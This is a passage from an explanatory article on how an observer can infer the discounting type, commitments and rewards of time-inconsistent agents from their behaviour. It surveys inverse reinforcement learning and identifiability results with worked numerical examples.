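| Bound or resolute | its objective on the day it committed itself |
| Consistent | its one objective, and the summary of the past on which that objective depends |

A naive agent replans at every date, so its action on day 10 depends on its history and its day-10 objective, and an observer can't predict that action from the agent's day-0 plan. If the agent's discount weights depend only on the delay from the current date, the observer can derive all its objectives from a single discount function.

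A sophisticated agent is harder to predict than a naive one because even its first action depends on what its later selves, including the last, would do. Suppose the unpleasant task costs 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the step at which the agent does it. If each self counts later costs at 0.39 of their value, the agent does the task at step 2. If the agent is slightly more impatient and the figure is 0.38, the step-2 self would leave the task until step 4, so the first self does it immediately. A naive agent leaves the task to the last step at any figure below 0.6, so the observer only needs to know that the figure is below 0.6.

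An observer who knows all of an agent's objectives may still be unable to predict what it will do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, gives an example with a sophisticated hyperbolic agent that can stop and collect 1/2 or continue. If it continues, its next self chooses between 1 immediately and 2 a step later, which that self values equally. To the first self, continuing is worth 1/2 if the next self takes the 1, and 2/3 if it waits for the 2. The first self may therefore stop if the next self would take the 1, but will certainly continue if the next self would wait. To predict the first choice, the observer has to know how the next self breaks the tie. Skalse and Abate get a unique prediction by assuming that the agent chooses at random, with equal probabilities, among equally good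 options.

If an agent has committed itself, the observer can ignore its later objectives, provided that the commitment holds. If the commitment relies on a penalty, the observer needs some knowledge of those objectives to check whether it will hold, because a penalty that is too small won't change the agent's later choice.

The difficulty in predicting a consistent agent is knowing the relevant facts about its past. An agent that wants the highest single reward needs to keep track of only the highest reward it has received so far, which an observer can also record. An agent that follows Machina's rule also takes into account past risks that never materialized, and these may have left no trace in its present circumstances.

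### Agents that make the same choice

Suppose several agents face the running example and honestly announce on day 0 what they expect to do on day 10. The observer also offers each agent a device that removes the 10.

| Agent | Announces on day 0 | Does on day 10 | Most it would pay on day 0 for the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic | will wait for the 15 | takes the 10 | 0 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | will take the 10 | takes the 10 | 0.34 |
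| Exponential, factor 0.6 | will take the 10 | takes the 10 | 0 |
| Resolute hyperbolic | will wait for the 15 | waits | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, already facing a penalty of 3 | will wait for the 15 | waits | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, anchored on day 0 | will wait for the 15 | waits | 0 |
| Exponential, factor 0.9 | will wait for the 15 | waits | 0 |

From the choice on day 10, an observer can tell only which agents take the 10 and which wait. Comparing that choice with each agent's announcement identifies the naive agent, the only one that doesn't do what it said. The sophisticated agent and the impatient exponential agent make the same announcement and the same choice, but an observer can tell them apart by offering the device for 0.30. The sophisticated agent buys it, while the exponential agent declines because on day 0 it already wants the 10, as it does on day 10.

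The device doesn't help an observer tell apart the four agents that wait. A choice between 10 on day 100 and 10.5 on day 101 distinguishes the anchored agent, which waits, from the exponential agent, which doesn't. The resolute agent acts like the anchored one as long as its plan covers the choice. If it unexpectedly faced a choice on day 50 between 10 immediately and 15 the next day, it would have no plan to follow and might take the 10.

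In some environments, an observer can tell the three kinds of agent apart by their behaviour alone. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and receive 30 one step later. It can also go home, either at the start or after buying the membership. With weights of 1/(1 + delay), buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent would rather go home. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the naive agent buys it and goes home, and the sophisticated agent goes home without buying it.

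No exponential discounter who knew these payoffs would buy the membership and then go home, because that means paying 1 for nothing. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) also finds, in a more general model of agents working towards a goal, that naive agents sometimes give up partway but sophisticated agents never do. An abandoned project is therefore evidence of naivety, unless the agent learned something on the way. The sophisticated agent is hard to identify, since an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 would also go straight home.

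### When the observer doesn't know the payoffs

In these examples the observer knows what every option is worth to the agent, which is rare outside an experiment. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) considers an agent that can complete a task at any time before a deadline. Its payoff from the task varies randomly between periods but always follows the same distribution. The observer knows the exact probability that the agent will act in each period, but not the distribution of payoffs.

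An agent may put off a task because it is impatient or because a later day might offer a better payoff. Heidhues and Strack prove that an observer cannot tell which from the timing alone. A quasi-hyperbolic agent always becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches, but a time-consistent agent, a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent and a fully naive one could each produce any such pattern, given a suitable distribution of payoffs.

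Researchers can get an estimate by assuming a particular payoff distribution, but the assumption largely determines the answer. In one example, the agent is consistent (its β is 1) and its payoffs are uniformly distributed. An analyst who wrongly assumes one of four other common distributions gets an estimate of β between 0.56 and 0.82, even if they know δ and the true mean and variance of the payoffs.

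An observer can learn more by asking the agent in each period what it would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. The chance of an easier day is worth less as the deadline approaches, because fewer days remain. A consistent agent's valuation of waiting therefore falls quickly, while a present-biased agent's falls more slowly. In Heidhues and Strack's example, the analyst learns almost nothing about β from five periods of answers, but can estimate it closely from twenty if δ is known to be 1.

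An observer can't always tell from an agent's response to an offer of commitment whether the agent is inconsistent. Heidhues and Strack show that, in their setting, even a sophisticated agent never pays for an earlier deadline, so an agent that refuses one may still be inconsistent. Suppose the task is always unpleasant and the agent has ten days instead of nine. If it does nothing today, then tomorrow it faces the nine-day problem, but all the unpleasantness is a day further away and so counts for less. The longer deadline therefore can't be worse. Buying a commitment device doesn't prove a conflict between selves either, since Gul and Pesendorfer's agent will pay to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

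Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a similar result for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent that makes many kinds of choices up to a fixed end date. Even if the observer knows how likely the agent is to choose each action in every situation, any values of β and δ fit these probabilities exactly when paired with suitable utilities. The proof starts from the last period, where there is no future to consider, so the observer can infer from the probabilities how much better each action is than the others. In the period before, the observer can calculate what the future is worth for the chosen β and δ, and attribute whatever is left to present utility. The same step then works for each earlier period.

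To infer β and δ, the observer has to restrict the utilities. One way is to find a circumstance that affects what the agent can expect later but not what it gets now. Abbring and colleagues show that two such restrictions usually leave a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ. In practice, data of this kind give a precise estimate of βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately. Abbring and colleagues think demand for commitment might work better, because it is more closely tied to preference reversals. As of 2020, they knew of no formal method for such models that used it.

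### When the observer knows the rewards

If the rewards are known, the equilibrium behaviour of some inconsistent agents differs from that of every ordinary maximiser. No single set of discount weights has an optimal policy that matches it (Lattimore and Hutter, Theorem 21).

Their proof adapts the three-step game among selves described earlier, with the same weights. The first self can stop and collect 4, or collect 1 and let the second self choose. The second self can take an early reward or wait, and waiting brings 1 and then 3. The new version begins with a random choice between two equally likely branches, which differ only in the size of the early reward.

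| | Early reward of 3 | Early reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the second self of taking it | 9 | 3 |
| Value to the second self of waiting | 6 | 6 |
| What the second self does | takes it | waits |
| Value to the first self of continuing | 5 | 9 |
| Value to the first self of stopping | 8 | 8 |
| What the first self does | stops | continues |

Cutting the early reward from 3 to 1 makes the first self continue, because the later self is no longer tempted to take it. An ordinary maximiser can't react this way. It expects to choose later by its present weights, so shrinking a reward available after continuing can never make continuing more attractive to it.

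Let the maximiser's weights for the three steps be a, b and c. If it stops when the early reward is 3, then 4a must be at least a + b + 3c, since waiting for the final 3 was one of its options. If it continues when the early reward is 1, then a + b + 3c must be at least 4a. Both can hold only if 4a = a + b + 3c. Lowering the final reward in the second branch from 3 to 2.9 rules out this case too, unless all three weights are zero, and doesn't change the equilibrium.

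Lattimore and Hutter slightly overstate the point when they say that any maximiser will behave the same in both branches. A maximiser with weights of 1, 2 and 0 continues when the early reward is 3 and stops when it is 1, but the equilibrium agent does the opposite.

An observer who fits an ordinary maximiser to the agent's behaviour in the first branch will therefore wrongly predict that it also stops in the second. Abbring and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because they let the observer choose the utilities. Such an observer could make a maximiser stop at the early 3 too by adding a penalty for continuing past it, but would then be wrong about what the agent finds rewarding.

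### When the observer knows how the agent discounts

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about the rewards if the observer knew the agent's discount function and whether the agent was naive, sophisticated or resolute. They assume that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. They also let the agent make mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), as under entropy regularisation.

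Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a situation doesn't change these probabilities, so the observer can learn how much better one action is than another, but not how good the situation itself is. Skalse and Abate prove that this is exactly what the observer can't learn about naive and sophisticated agents. For any choice of amounts, one per situation, some other reward function shifts the values by those amounts and produces the same behaviour. They leave the exact answer for resolute agents open. A resolute agent's values depend on the date, but the reward functions in the paper don't, so some shifts may not correspond to any reward function.

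This gap is harmless if the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment, since all the remaining reward functions give the same prediction. It matters if the discount function changes. Suppose a hyperbolic agent chooses between a reward now and another tomorrow, which it counts at half its value:

| Possible rewards | Advantage of taking the reward now, hyperbolic agent | Choice with a constant factor of 0.9 |
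|---|---|---|
| 10 now, 15 tomorrow | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | wait (13.5 against 10) |
| 5 now, 5 tomorrow | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | take it now (5 against 4.5) |

The hyperbolic agent behaves identically in the two cases, so the observer can't tell which rewards are the true ones. Someone using a discount factor of 0.9 to choose on the agent's behalf would not know whether to wait.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents in nearly every environment of the kind they study, whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a delay of one step. An observer who has learned an agent's rewards only from its behaviour may therefore be unable to predict what the agent will do after it anchors its weights.

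The observer could settle this case by offering the agent a chance to remove the earlier reward ten days in advance. The agent would accept if the rewards were 10 and 15, but not if they were 5 and 5. However, the theorem also covers environments that include such an offer, so the observer still couldn't rule out some other reward functions.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

An observer usually knows neither an agent's rewards nor its type. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers both at once. The program compares many possible agents, which differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how often they err, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. For each one, it calculates how likely that agent would be to take the observed actions and raises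 or lowers the agent's probability accordingly.

In one example, someone walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. One person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a donut shop, and stops to eat donuts instead. The program infers that the person either acts very erratically or is naive. If the person is naive, they must prefer the café, since they headed for it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts. Another person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, as a sophisticated agent might. But if a noodle shop on that route is closed, the person may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

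In a third case, the same person eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by the longer route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. A version that does not model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an error.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with people who saw the same maps:

- They asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The people gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it.
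- They asked 71 others, who had not seen the earlier trips, to write their own explanations. For each route, the three most common kinds were also the three that the program scored highest. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over time inconsistency.
- They showed 50 people the three lunches, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is not clearly a majority.

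In these tests, the program's inferences from simple behaviour were similar to people's, but the tests can't show whether those inferences were correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding better standards than human judgement is a priority for later work.

The usual model still has a single constant discount factor. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods that economists and computer scientists use. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps. They stress that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the agent is consistent.

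*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting the reward function change over time, for instance because preferences change. Rewards that vary with the date can represent anchored weights, but not sliding ones.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still finding out what it likes, and notes that earlier models of people's errors assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. A learning agent could also buy a gym membership and then go home, because it discovered that it hates exercise. An observer could tell it from a naive agent by offering both another membership. The learning agent would refuse, while the naive agent would buy it and go home again.
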